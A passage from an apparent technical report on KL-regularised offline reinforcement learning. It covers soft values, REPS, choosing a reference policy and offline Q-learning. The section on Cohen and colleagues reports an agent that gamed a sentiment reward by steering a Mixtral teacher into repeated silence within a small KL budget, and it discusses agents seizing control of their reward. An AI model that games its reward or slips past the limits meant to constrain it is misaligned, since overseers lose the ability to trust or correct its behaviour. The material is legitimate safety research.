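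Away from that regime the choice matters more. Zhou and colleagues criticise CD and VAS, two earlier methods for steering a language model's output, for putting the reference model's own Q in the exponent. They prove that in some simple problems this fails to maximise reward or to stay close to the reference. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their method, which uses the soft-optimal Q, was more accurate than the earlier ones at a smaller KL divergence. That comparison does not isolate the choice of Q, because their method also gathers new data during training and fits its values with a different loss. On a path-finding task where pre-trained models learn a faulty shortcut, CD did about as well as their method.

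*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) examines the same distinction for text, where each decision is the next token (a word or part of a word). The advantages of the model that generated the data give a Gibbs target for each token. The product of these targets equals the Gibbs policy over whole responses only if the product of their normalisers is the same for every response. At the clinic, the product of the normalisers varies because only patients given B have the follow-up, which has its own normaliser. Zhang shows that the product of the targets does equal the Gibbs policy over whole responses when the targets use soft-optimal values instead.

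### What a policy loses over a whole path

For a single decision, a policy's penalised score falls short of the best by β times its KL divergence from the Gibbs policy. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves the counterpart for sequences:

V*(start) − V^π(start) = β · KL(P^π‖P*)

P^π and P* are the probabilities of whole *paths* (full sequences of states and actions) under π and under the optimal policy. Both use the real transition probabilities. The identity also holds for policies that depend on the patient's whole history.

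The proof follows one path and adds up its log-ratios. By the third soft Bellman equation, β·log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] equals Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the reward plus the expected next value minus the current value. Without discounting, most of the values cancel between neighbouring steps, leaving

β · log[P*(path)/P_ref(path)] = total reward + Σ_t (E[V(s_{t+1})] − V(s_{t+1})) − V*(start)

The middle sum adds up the expected next value minus the actual one at each step, so it is negative on lucky paths and positive on unlucky ones. It averages to zero under every policy, because the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and action, don't depend on the policy. Averaging the equation over the paths of π and subtracting it from β·KL(P^π‖P_ref) gives the result. Liu handles discounting by treating 1 − γ as the chance that the path ends after each step.

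The transition probabilities are the same in P^π and P*, so they cancel in the ratio. The path divergence is therefore the sum of the divergences at each decision, weighted by how often π reaches that decision, so poor decisions in states that π never reaches add nothing to it. In the table, the policy built from the doctors' Q is correct at the follow-up, so all of its shortfall of 0.089 arises at the first visit.

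The identity also gives the score of a plan that is only half carried out. Suppose the clinic adopts the optimal policy for the first visit, but the doctors still decide the follow-up as they did before. Under this plan, 57.8 per cent of patients reach the follow-up, where the doctors' choice has a divergence of 0.855 from the optimal one. The score therefore falls 0.494 short of the optimum, to 1.206, which is lower than the 1.235 for changing nothing. The soft-optimal Q is calculated on the assumption that the optimal policy will also make the later decisions, so the clinic has to ensure that it does.

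### Reweighting whole trajectories rewards luck

If every action has a fixed consequence, we can find the optimal policy without backward induction. We multiply the probability of each path under the reference policy by exp(total reward/β), renormalise, and read off how often each action occurs. At the clinic, the reweighted paths sum to the same 5.475, and B followed by the second course makes up 55 per cent of the total, which is also its probability under the optimal policy.

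Zhou and colleagues use this fact to compute soft values without backward recursion. In a deterministic problem, the soft value V(s) is β times the log of the average of exp(total future reward/β) over continuations drawn from the reference policy. They apply this to language models, where adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) includes a proof that, when the policy itself chooses the next state, the optimal policy's final outcomes follow the reference distribution multiplied by the exponentiated reward.

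With chance the shortcut fails. Suppose a doctor chooses between a treatment that always earns 1 and a gamble that earns 5 with probability 10 per cent and otherwise nothing. The reference picks each half the time, and β = 1. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the correct Gibbs policy gives it a probability of

e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^1) = 0.38

Reweighting the paths gives the sure treatment a weight of e¹ = 2.72. The gamble gets a weight of 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁰ = 15.74, so its probability is 15.74/(15.74 + 2.72) = 0.85.

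The reweighted paths also overstate the chance of winning. Among the paths that gamble, 94 per cent win, although the real chance is 10 per cent. A policy can gamble 85 per cent of the time, as the reweighted paths do, but it cannot change the odds of winning. Such a policy earns 0.57 on average, compared with 0.75 for the reference and 0.81 for the correct policy. Its penalised score is 0.30, which is below the best score of 0.78 by exactly its KL divergence from the correct policy. Lowering β makes this worse, because the reweighted policy then gambles almost always while the correct one almost never does.

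The path equation shows that the correct log-ratio contains a term that offsets luck. Reweighting by total reward leaves this term out. The soft Bellman equations average over chance before exponentiating, and reversing that order changes the result. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, exponentiating them before averaging adds σ²/(2β) to an action's apparent value. At β = 1, a treatment whose outcomes have a standard deviation of 2 therefore appears two points better than it is. This error would remain even in a log of a million patients, because it does not come from having too little data.

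*Reinforcement Learning* describes the standard fix for methods that treat control as Bayesian inference. They approximate the reweighted distribution using only distributions over paths that keep the true transition probabilities, so only the action probabilities can change. The issue arises for language models when they call outside tools, such as a search engine, whose results can vary. Zhang applies the identities that sum quantities along a single response only to tools whose output is determined by what came before, and derives averaged versions that allow for random outputs.

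Chance also weakens the limit on how far the optimal policy can move from the reference. Suppose each of H steps has a reward between 0 and 1. Without chance, the path equation contains only the total reward, which is at most H, minus a value that is at least zero, so no path becomes more than exp(H/β) times as likely as under the reference. If β = H, an event that occurs once in a million cases under the reference would then occur at most about 2.7 times in a million under the optimal policy.

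With chance the luck term can keep growing. Imagine a policy that favours a promising action at every step, where the promise usually comes true and ends the sequence. A path on which it fails ten times running includes ten actions that the optimal policy prefers, so the path's probability rises ten times over, although it has earned nothing. Liu proves a weaker bound for discounted problems, with H = 1/(1−γ):

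P_ref(event) ≥ exp(−2.75H/β) · P*(event)^(1 + 6H/β)

At β = H, this allows the one-in-a-million event a probability of up to about 21 per cent under the optimal policy. The bound may be loose, but some weakening is unavoidable, because in a chain of decisions that Liu constructs, with γ close to one, an event of that rarity becomes at least five times as likely. The reference policy therefore gives a much firmer guarantee that catastrophes will stay rare where actions have fixed consequences.

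### Where the equations came from

Control theorists studied a version of the problem in which reweighting whole paths is correct despite randomness. In 2006 Emanuel Todorov introduced what were later called *linearly solvable* decision processes. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that the controller in these problems chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, rather than choosing an action that leads to a random next state. It incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence of these probabilities from the *passive dynamics*, which describe how the system behaves without control. Without this penalty, the controller would always move to the state with the lowest loss.

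Taking the exponential of the value makes the equations linear. With w(s) = exp(V(s)/β) and a reward r(s) for each state,

w(s) = exp(r(s)/β) · Σ_s′ p(s′|s) · w(s′)

where p is the passive dynamics, and the best controller moves to s′ with probability proportional to p(s′|s)·w(s′). *Goal Kernel Planning* (2020) describes the solution as an eigenvector of a matrix, so standard linear algebra replaces the repeated maximisation of ordinary planning. The support property is there too. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) points out that the passive dynamics give physically forbidden transitions a probability of zero, and the controller cannot make them possible at any finite cost.

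For such a controller, the right answer to the earlier example would be to gamble 85 per cent of the time and win 94 per cent of those gambles, for a penalised score of 2.22. It could make good luck more likely by accepting a KL penalty. A doctor can't do this, and the gap between 2.22 and the attainable 0.78 comes from assuming that the doctor can.

Bert Kappen studied the continuous-time counterpart at about the same time, with control that acts on a system through the same channel as random noise and has a quadratic cost. *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017) notes that the problem becomes linear if the control cost is lower where the noise is greater. The KL divergence explains this condition, since shifting the mean of a normal distribution with variance σ² by u gives a divergence of u²/(2σ²) nats. According to *Multiscale Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion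 Wavelets* (2016), the solution of Todorov's discrete problem converges to the continuous one as the number of states grows and the time steps shrink. If the passive dynamics are uniform, the KL cost reduces to a bonus for randomness, and *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) describes the problem as equivalent to maximum entropy control.

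### Relative Entropy Policy Search

Passive dynamics describe nature, not a record of someone's decisions. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, brought the data into the problem. They argued that ordinary optimal control has no notion of the sampled data, and that choosing a policy purely by its apparent return eliminates states in which only bad actions happen to have been tried. Their method, known as REPS, maximises average reward under a hard limit ε on how far the new behaviour may depart from the old:

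KL(p‖q) ≤ ε

Here q(s,a) is the observed frequency of each state-action pair, and p(s,a) is its long-run frequency under the new policy. Further constraints require p to sum to one and to be consistent with the transitions, so that patients enter each state as often as they leave it.

Van Hoof and colleagues write out the derivation, which follows the same steps as for a single decision. The consistency constraint gets a multiplier V(s) for every state, and the KL limit gets one that plays the part of β. Setting the derivative with respect to p(s,a) to zero gives

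p(s,a) ∝ q(s,a) · exp(δ(s,a)/β), with δ(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s)

δ is the *Bellman error*, the amount by which an action's reward plus the expected next value exceeds the value of the current state. Dividing p(s,a) by its sum over the actions in state s gives the policy, π(a|s) ∝ q(s,a)·exp(δ(s,a)/β). V(s) cancels because it is the same for every action in a state, so this is again a Gibbs policy. Minimising a single convex function of the data gives both V and β.

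REPS limits a different divergence, so this V is not the soft value. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) compares the two. A penalty on the policy alone leads to the soft Bellman equations, which normalise separately in each state, whereas the REPS penalty leads to one normalisation over all states and actions. The REPS divergence equals the divergence between the state frequencies plus the average divergence between the action probabilities, and the penalty used elsewhere in this report includes only the second part.

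The difference can be large in a long-running process. Suppose that each day doctors have a 1 per cent chance of admitting a patient who is at home and a 1 per cent chance of discharging a patient who is in hospital. The patient then spends half the time in hospital. A new policy that doubles the admission rate and halves the discharge rate raises this share to 80 per cent. The average divergence between the action probabilities is only 0.002 nats a day, but the divergence between the state frequencies is 0.19 nats. A limit on the joint frequencies would therefore take account of this change, even though it looks negligible when measured one day at a time.

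The original algorithm estimates δ from samples. When states are continuous, the same state and action rarely recur, so each estimate relies on a single observed next state. Exponentiating that estimate gives extra weight to actions that were followed by lucky outcomes, just as reweighting trajectories does. Van Hoof and colleagues replace the observed next state with an estimated average over similar states and actions. One reason they give is to support learning in random systems.

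Peters and colleagues tested REPS as an iterative method that gathered new samples with each updated policy. On three small problems, averaged over 150 runs, it outperformed two policy-gradient methods whose settings they had tuned. Their most instructive result came from simulated table tennis, where a robot had a large set of ready-made strokes and REPS learned which to use for each incoming ball. The reward was 1 for a successful hit and 0 for a miss. When the starting policy succeeded about 24 per cent of the time, learning could stop improving early, at a success rate of about 39 per cent. With a better starting policy, the success rate reached up to about 59 per cent.

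The paper reports neither the better policy's initial success rate nor how many runs produced these figures, so they show that the starting policy mattered but not how much. This dependence would be expected from the formula, because each update multiplies the frequencies of strokes already tried. A good stroke that the first policy hardly ever used therefore has few chances to gain weight before other strokes dominate.

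## Choosing the reference policy

A KL penalty protects only what its reference policy represents, so staying close to each of the four main candidates for learning from logged data protects something different.

| Reference | What closeness protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded action probabilities | Keeps the learner on actions that the log covers | Few logs contain them, and they preserve bad habits |
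| A model fitted to imitate the log | The same, as far as the model is accurate | It can give probability to actions nobody took |
| A trusted policy that did not produce the log | Conduct that the trusted person would accept | The log may hardly cover its actions |
| The learner's previous version | Stability from one update to the next | Many small updates can add up to a large departure |

A learner can also use a uniform reference, which reduces the KL penalty to a bonus for randomness, as *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) notes. Such a reference contains no information about the log. At the clinic, with β = 1, the resulting policy would give the overrated treatment D to 79 per cent of patients, compared with 13 per cent when the doctors' policy is the reference.

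### Recorded probabilities and fitted models

A recommender system that picks items at random can store the probability of each pick. Doctors don't record these probabilities, so the clinic has to estimate their policy from the log. If they choose D for exactly 1 per cent of patients, the number of D records in a log of 1,000 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3, so a log could easily contain 7 or 13.

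In the Gibbs policy, overstating an action's reference probability by a factor k has the same effect as overstating its value by β·log k. At β = 1, doubling action D's reference probability is equivalent to adding 0.69 to its estimated value. The rarest actions have the noisiest reference probabilities and value estimates.

Recorded probabilities also show whether an action is missing from the log by chance or because the doctors never take it. A treatment they choose once in 1,000 cases has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a log of 1,000. Raw frequencies would then give it zero probability, whereas most fitted models give every action some probability. Suppose the clinic considers a fifth treatment, E, that nobody has used, and smooths the frequencies by adding one to each treatment's count. E's reference probability becomes 1 in 1,005. If a value model extrapolates that E has a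 value of 10, the Gibbs policy at β = 1 gives E to 84 per cent of patients, but would give it to nobody if the reference policy used raw frequencies.

The error can be worse when actions are continuous. Suppose half the doctors give doses around 20 mg and the other half around 80 mg, each with a standard deviation of 5 mg. The best-fitting single bell curve is centred on 50 mg, a dose practically nobody gave, and has a standard deviation of about 30 mg. It puts 38 per cent of its probability between 35 and 65 mg, a range that contains only about one in 740 of the doctors' doses.

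A new policy that gives doses around 50 mg, with the same 5 mg spread, would have a divergence of only 1.3 nats from the fitted curve but about 14 nats from what the doctors actually did. The penalty for moving to an untested dose would therefore be modest. Some methods instead penalise the squared distance from logged actions, which Hu and colleagues describe as a KL penalty for policies with a bell-curve shape. These methods have the same problem, because 50 mg is also the single dose with the smallest average squared distance from the log. A model with two peaks would fix this example, but someone has to notice the two groups or use a model flexible enough to find them.

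The fitted model gives too much probability to doses the doctors avoided because standard fitting minimises KL(behaviour‖model), which hardly increases when the model also covers those doses. The learner's penalty, KL(policy‖model), strongly discourages those doses only if the model gives them very low probability.

### A trusted policy that did not produce the log

A clinic that distrusts its past practice may prefer to use a respected doctor's policy as the reference. Hao and colleagues warn that the penalty then no longer ties the learner to the log. Their theory makes this warning concrete by requiring the log to cover all the actions that the reference allows in every state the optimal policy visits. This condition holds automatically if the log came from the reference policy.

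Suppose a senior doctor elsewhere gives A to 30 per cent of such patients, B to 30, C to 10 and D to 30. With her policy as the reference and β = 1, the Gibbs policy gives D to 85 per cent of patients, based on the same 10 records. She may have good reasons for using D, but they don't make the clinic's estimate of 4.0 more accurate. Using her policy as the reference limits how far the clinic departs from her practice, but the clinic needs some other protection against estimation errors.

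The reference can also be trained on the best part of the log. Hu and colleagues trained three imitators on simulated walking and hopping data, one each on the top, median and bottom 5 per cent of runs by performance, and used each as the reference for the same learning method. The top reference beat the bottom one on all four datasets, and the learned policy matched or outperformed its reference each time. The quality of the reference therefore matters a good deal. But selecting by outcome is riskier where outcomes are random, as at the clinic, where the top 5 per cent of patients would include D's luckiest patient.

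### Fixed and moving references

A fixed reference also limits improvement when the logged policy was poor. In one experiment by Hu and colleagues, an agent had to cross a grid to the upper right, using data from a policy that moved down or left 80 per cent of the time. The learner with a fixed reference did badly when the penalty was large. Their alternative method starts with the logged policy as the reference, then uses each new policy as the reference for the next. This method found the best route at every penalty they tried.

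A moving reference achieves this by weakening the total penalty. If Q stays the same, k updates from the original policy π₀ give

π_k(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(k·Q(a)/β)

This is the Gibbs policy for a temperature of β/k. At the clinic with β = 5, the policy gives D to 1.7 per cent of patients after one update, 13 per cent after five and 66 per cent after ten. Each policy diverges from the previous one by less than 0.04 nats, but the tenth is 2.5 nats from the doctors' policy. KL divergences do not obey the triangle inequality, so the total divergence can exceed the sum of the steps.

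Hu and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, their method approaches the best policy that uses only actions the behaviour policy allows. The shortfall after t updates is at most

√(2·log(number of actions)/t) / (1−γ)²

for a suitable β. The proof takes the value of each policy as known, so it offers no protection against the clinic's error about D.

Hu and colleagues got poor performance when they used neural networks with the moving reference alone. They suggest that a few gradient steps solve each update only approximately, so the policy strays outside the logged actions and the errors build up. Their practical method therefore divides the penalty between the previous policy and the behaviour policy. With only 10 per cent of the penalty on the previous policy, the method learned quickly but stopped improving too early. With 90 per cent, its final performance could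 be poor, so they mostly used 50 or 70 per cent.

The combined penalty scored a total of 1,761 points over 23 standard tasks, compared with 1,185 for the fixed-reference method it extends. Almost half the gain came from six maze tasks, where success depends on joining useful parts of different unsuccessful routes. This supports using both references, though the settings needed tuning.

Lin and colleagues also use both the behaviour policy and the previous policy as references, for separate purposes. Their method trains several models of how the environment responds and uses them to generate additional experience. A penalty for departing from the behaviour policy discourages actions outside the data. A limit on the KL divergence from the previous policy steadies the updates, because the states the policy visits and the weights on the models both change during training.

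Removing the fixed reference lowered the average score on all 18 datasets, by between 5 and 79 per cent, with a median fall of about 12 per cent. Taking small steps was therefore not enough to replace a reference that keeps the policy close to the data. The comparison kept the limit on each step, so it does not show whether that limit also helps.

### Why closeness to an imitator is not closeness to the person

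The bell curve failed partly because it had the wrong shape, but Cohen and colleagues (UAI 2025) argue that even an ideal imitator would be an unreliable reference. An imitator is trained to make KL(person‖imitator) small, while safety requires a small KL(policy‖person). For the imitator that gives one patient in 1,000 a drug the senior doctor never uses, KL(person‖imitator) is only 0.001 nats, but KL(policy‖person) is infinite if the policy copies the imitator.

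A good imitator should leave some probability on such actions, because in an unfamiliar situation it can't know what the person would do. This does little harm if the imitator simply acts, since unlikely actions remain unlikely. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. A learner that maximises reward is more dangerous, because it searches for unlikely actions with high estimated value and makes them common.

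Cohen and colleagues make this precise with *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction. The imitator's prediction is a weighted average over every predictor that a computer program can express. A program that is n bits long has prior weight 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more weight. The imitator then updates the weights on the trusted person's behaviour.

Their main theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before. For any value v below the best attainable, some policy achieves more than v from that point on, and its total divergence from the imitator is at most

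Δ · log 2 nats, with Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something, U is the function being maximised, and ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for searching over policies and switching between them. (The theorem as printed has a looser constant than its proof supports.)

The proof pairs each predictor with a modified copy that makes identical predictions until E happens, then predicts that the person will follow a near-optimal policy for U. This takes at most Δ extra bits of code, so the copy's prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Data from before E cannot change their relative weights, however much of it there is. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's posterior weight is therefore on predictors of the near-optimal policy. The total KL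 penalty for following that policy is at most Δ·log 2 nats, even if it continues for years.

At the clinic, E could be the first patient of 2030. No record from an earlier year shows what the doctor does in 2030, and the event takes very little code to describe. A learner could imitate her until then, using little of the KL divergence it is allowed, and use the rest to depart from her policy afterwards. More training data would help only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

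The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but a real learner may not find it. The policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward is bad, an assumption Cohen and colleagues defend for agents that could seize control of their own reward. They also call d small, but even 100 characters of code, at 8 bits each, would allow a divergence of 555 nats, so the theorem doesn't show that a limit of 10 or 20 nats is unsafe. The theorem is more worrying for a penalty averaged over a long life, since 555 nats spread over a million actions is less than 0.001 nats per action.

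Cohen and colleagues also consider *total variation distance*, which measures how much probability has moved. They prove that, under a limit on this distance, only actions optimal for the learner's objective can gain probability, even when the reference is exactly the trusted person's policy. If the clinic allowed a tenth of the probability to move, its estimates would favour moving that whole tenth from A to D. The limit would allow this move even if the doctors had never used D, whereas a KL limit would then forbid it, so KL is the safer measure here.

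### A teacher that stops talking

To test whether the problem occurs in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The open language model Mixtral-8x7B served as both the student and the teacher's reference policy. After each student reply, the agent received a reward from 0 to 1, based on how positive a separate model judged the reply to sound. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. With the usual fixed penalty per token, the agent either learned nothing or ignored the penalty once it had found a rewarding strategy, so the researchers built a policy with a hard limit on its KL divergence over the whole episode.

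With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a neutral reward of 0.5, and silent exchanges took so few tokens that the agent could fit in many of them. The agent used much of its budget early to establish the silence. After a few empty replies, the reference model assigned high probability to another, so continuing used very little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges. With a budget of 10 nats, it used nearly all of it to make silence more likely but couldn't make it certain.

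Cohen and colleagues then had the language model GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues next doubled the episode to 512 tokens without changing the total KL budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent with a total budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Since most of the divergence occurs at the switch, a longer episode leaves more time after it. The average per token could therefore fall while behaviour moves further from the reference, so they recommend monitoring the total.

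The experiment clearly shows an agent using a small KL allowance to move a language model into a simple, repetitive pattern. It is weaker evidence that the people being imitated would not produce that pattern. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 comparable training conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, but they did not measure this. Mixtral's very broad training text may include worksheets and templates with blank lines after a speaker's name.

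The study was also small. It used one base model, one opening transcript and one deliberately crude reward, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10. The researchers discarded one of the four because it had earned much less reward. They also acknowledge that being optimal is not what makes silence simple, so the experiment does not test the theory's claim that near-optimal policies have short descriptions.

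Mixtral is not a Solomonoff predictor either, though some evidence suggests that language models approximate Bayesian prediction on small tasks. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) compared model predictions with Bayesian and ordinary least-squares predictions, and found the Bayesian ones closer in 85 to 99 per cent of contexts. The advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. This evidence makes the theory's starting point more plausible, but it doesn't show that language models favour short programs in new situations, as the proof requires.

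The penalty's role in industry also varies more than Cohen and colleagues suggest when they describe it as universal. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert presents it as part of learning from human feedback, but says that best practices differ for training on automatically verifiable rewards.

Forum discussions have mostly addressed what the penalty constrains. A contributor to *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* expects it to keep sentences natural without limiting long-term plans, so a model could write elegant paragraphs that lead up to an exploit of its reward. This intuition fits the teacher experiment, in which a few tokens with large penalties changed the whole conversation. In a discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one commenter proposed checking that outputs look normal both token by token and in summary. Repeated silence would probably stand out in a summary, though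 the commenter noted that the idea would need testing to see whether it works in general.

### A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

In Cohen and colleagues' remedy, the imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. To choose the set, it ranks models by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.

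Suppose two models of the senior doctor remain, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and α = 0.2. Both qualify.

| | A | B | C | D | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.05 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.02 | – |
| Bayesian average | 0.57 | 0.365 | 0.024 | 0.041 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The ordinary average gives C a probability of 2.4 per cent, which a reward-maximising learner could amplify. The pessimistic imitator gives C a probability of zero. The probabilities it assigns add up to only 87 per cent, and it asks the doctor the other 13 per cent of the time.

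If the true model of the doctor is in the set, the pessimistic imitator gives each action at most the probability that she does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from her, so any limit on the first also holds for the second. The true model stays in the set for ever with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is below δ times the true model's prior weight. Cohen and colleagues describe this change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

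The guarantee requires the true model to be among the candidates from the start, and someone has to choose α without knowing the true model's prior weight. It also requires a person who can answer the learner's requests for help. In theory, these requests eventually become rare, because the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. A learner with only a fixed log can't ask anyone during training, although a clinic could pass uncertain cases to a doctor once the policy is in use.

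The larger obstacle is computation. Cohen and colleagues knew of no tractable way to approximate the imitator, so they could not test it. An ensemble of models might come close, but where catastrophes are possible, they hesitate to recommend one without a strong argument that it covers every important possibility. For example, several imitators trained on the same log could all give probability to an action the doctor would never take.

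*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that can be run in practice. It draws an output from one of k models chosen at random and tends to accept it if enough of the models give it high probability. The acceptance probability is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give the output, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R rejections, the method abstains. The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, and this bound holds even if nobody knows which models are safest.

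This method filters the outputs of existing models, whereas Cohen and colleagues need a reference that stays safe while a learner optimises against it. The method also depends on agreement between the models, and Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, which would make the method abstain often.

A pessimistic imitator would also restrict useful behaviour. One participant in the forum discussion objected that the approach fails when people want an AI to do things they cannot do themselves. Another suggested that rewards may generalise further than behaviour, since a person can recognise a cure for malaria without recognising the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this objection and claim only that their approach could lead to decent superhuman performance without catastrophe.

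The caution can come from the reward model instead of the reference policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained language models with and without a KL penalty. The penalty helped considerably with an ordinary learned reward, but the policy did better without it when the reward model was trained to err on the low side. This result depends on the reward model being pessimistic about the outputs the policy finds, so the caution relies on the value estimates rather than the reference.

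## Estimating action values, and how much data that takes

An error of e in one action's estimated value multiplies that action's odds under the Gibbs policy by exp(e/β). Treatment D's estimate of 4.0 is 3.5 too high, which multiplies its odds by about 33 at β = 1, 2 at β = 5 and 1,100 at β = 0.5. A larger β limits the harm from this error but does not correct the estimate.

Overestimating the value of a rare action does far more harm than underestimating it. At β = 1, D's inflated estimate lowers the clinic's penalised score by 0.321 compared with the best policy. Underestimating D by 3.5 instead would lower the score by only 0.004, because the best policy hardly uses D. (The same underestimate for A, which the best policy uses often, would lower it by 0.48.) Most methods for estimating values from a log therefore either avoid looking up the values of unlogged actions or lower the estimates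 that the log supports poorly.

### Four ways to fit action values

In the two-visit version of the clinic, B's value at the first visit depends on which decision the learner expects at the follow-up, so the choice of method matters even without noise.

The simplest assumption is that the doctors will carry on as before. The learner then fits the behaviour policy's Q by minimising the average over the log of

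[r + γ·Q̄(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]²

where a′ is the action that the log records in the next state, and Q̄ is a slightly older copy of Q that keeps the target steady. This procedure, known as SARSA, looks up only logged actions, and it values B at 1.5. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, improved the policy just once using this Q. Their method beat the published results of iterative methods on a large part of D4RL, a standard set of offline learning problems. They argue that iterative methods do worse because estimates of each new policy's value vary a great deal, and repeated optimisation magnifies the errors.

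*Implicit Q-learning* also looks up only logged actions, but it allows for better decisions later. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, fit a separate state value V by minimising the average over the log of

|τ − 1(Q(s,a) < V(s))| · (Q(s,a) − V(s))²

where 1(·) is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. They then fit Q(s,a) to r + γV(s′) by ordinary squared error, which averages over chance and so avoids rewarding luck. The value of V that minimises this loss is called an *expectile*. At τ = 0.5 it is the plain average. With a larger τ, actions valued above V count for more, and as τ approaches one, V approaches the highest value among the actions that the behaviour policy takes. At the clinic's follow-up visit, where the doctors' two options earn 0 and 3 and are equally common, V works out at 3τ, so the common setting of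 0.7 values B at 2.1.

An expectile is not the soft value, so a Gibbs policy built from these estimates does not exactly maximise the penalised objective. Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Q-Learning*, found a loss that gives the soft value itself. It is the average over logged actions of

exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β) − (Q(s,a) − V(s))/β − 1

The derivative with respect to V is zero when exp((Q − V)/β) averages one, so V(s) is β times the log of the average of exp(Q(s,a)/β). This is the soft value with the behaviour policy as the reference. The learner needs no model of that policy, because the logged data contain its actions in the right proportions. As in implicit Q-learning, a separate squared-error step fits Q when outcomes are random. At β = 1 the method gives B a value of 2.355, its soft-optimal Q.

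The exponential makes this loss hard to minimise. In the one-visit clinic at β = 0.5, the D records are 1 per cent of the log but supply 66 per cent of the average of exp(Q/β). Learners usually train on small random batches, and a batch of 100 records has a 37 per cent chance of containing no D. Garg and colleagues acknowledge the optimisation difficulty and leave better stability to future work. A follow-up, *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024), uses a series expansion to approximate the exponential by a polynomial.

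The expectile is also less sensitive than the soft value to a single bad estimate. With correct values for the one-visit clinic, the expectile at τ = 0.7 and the soft value at β = 0.5 are almost identical, at 1.365 and 1.367. The error in D's estimate raises the expectile by only 0.05 but the soft value by 0.54, because an action's influence on the expectile grows in proportion to its distance from V, while its influence on the soft value grows exponentially.

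*Conservative Q-learning*, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks up unlogged actions on purpose so that it can push their values down. It adds a term to half the usual squared error:

α · (average of Q over actions from μ − average of Q over logged actions)

Here μ is a distribution that favours actions with high estimates, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. In the most common version, the first average becomes log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)), summed over every available action. For a single decision with μ held fixed, setting the derivative to zero gives

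Q(a) = ordinary estimate − α·[μ(a)/π_b(a) − 1]

where π_b is the behaviour policy. If μ is the clinic's raw Gibbs policy at β = 1, the method lowers D by 12α and raises A by 0.35α. It targets a deliberately low estimate of the current policy's Q. Kumar and colleagues prove that, when μ is the policy under evaluation and α is large enough, the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value with high probability. The α they need shrinks as the log grows.

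Garg and colleagues show that applying their loss directly to Q makes a similar adjustment, deducting β·log[π(a)/π_b(a)], which is 2.57β for D. The logarithm grows much more slowly than the ratio, so conservative Q-learning more heavily penalises actions that π chooses many times more often than π_b does.

| Method | Actions it looks up | Q it targets | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA | Logged only | The behaviour policy's | 1.5 |
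| Implicit Q-learning (2021) | Logged only | Between the behaviour policy's and the best that logged actions allow | 2.1 at τ = 0.7 |
| Extreme Q-learning (2023) | Logged only | Soft-optimal | 2.355 at β = 1 |
| Conservative Q-learning (2020) | Logged and unlogged | The current policy's, deliberately lowered | Depends on α and the policy |

### How the methods compare in practice

Garg and colleagues list normalised scores on three groups of D4RL tasks. The averages below also include plain imitation of the log.

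| Method | Locomotion (9 tasks) | Mazes (6 tasks) | Kitchen (3 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 51.9 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| One improvement on SARSA's Q | 76.1 | 20.9 | – |
| Conservative Q-learning | 77.6 | 50.6 | 48.2 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 77.0 | 63.0 | 53.3 |
| Extreme Q-learning | 80.6 | 64.3 | 67.0 |

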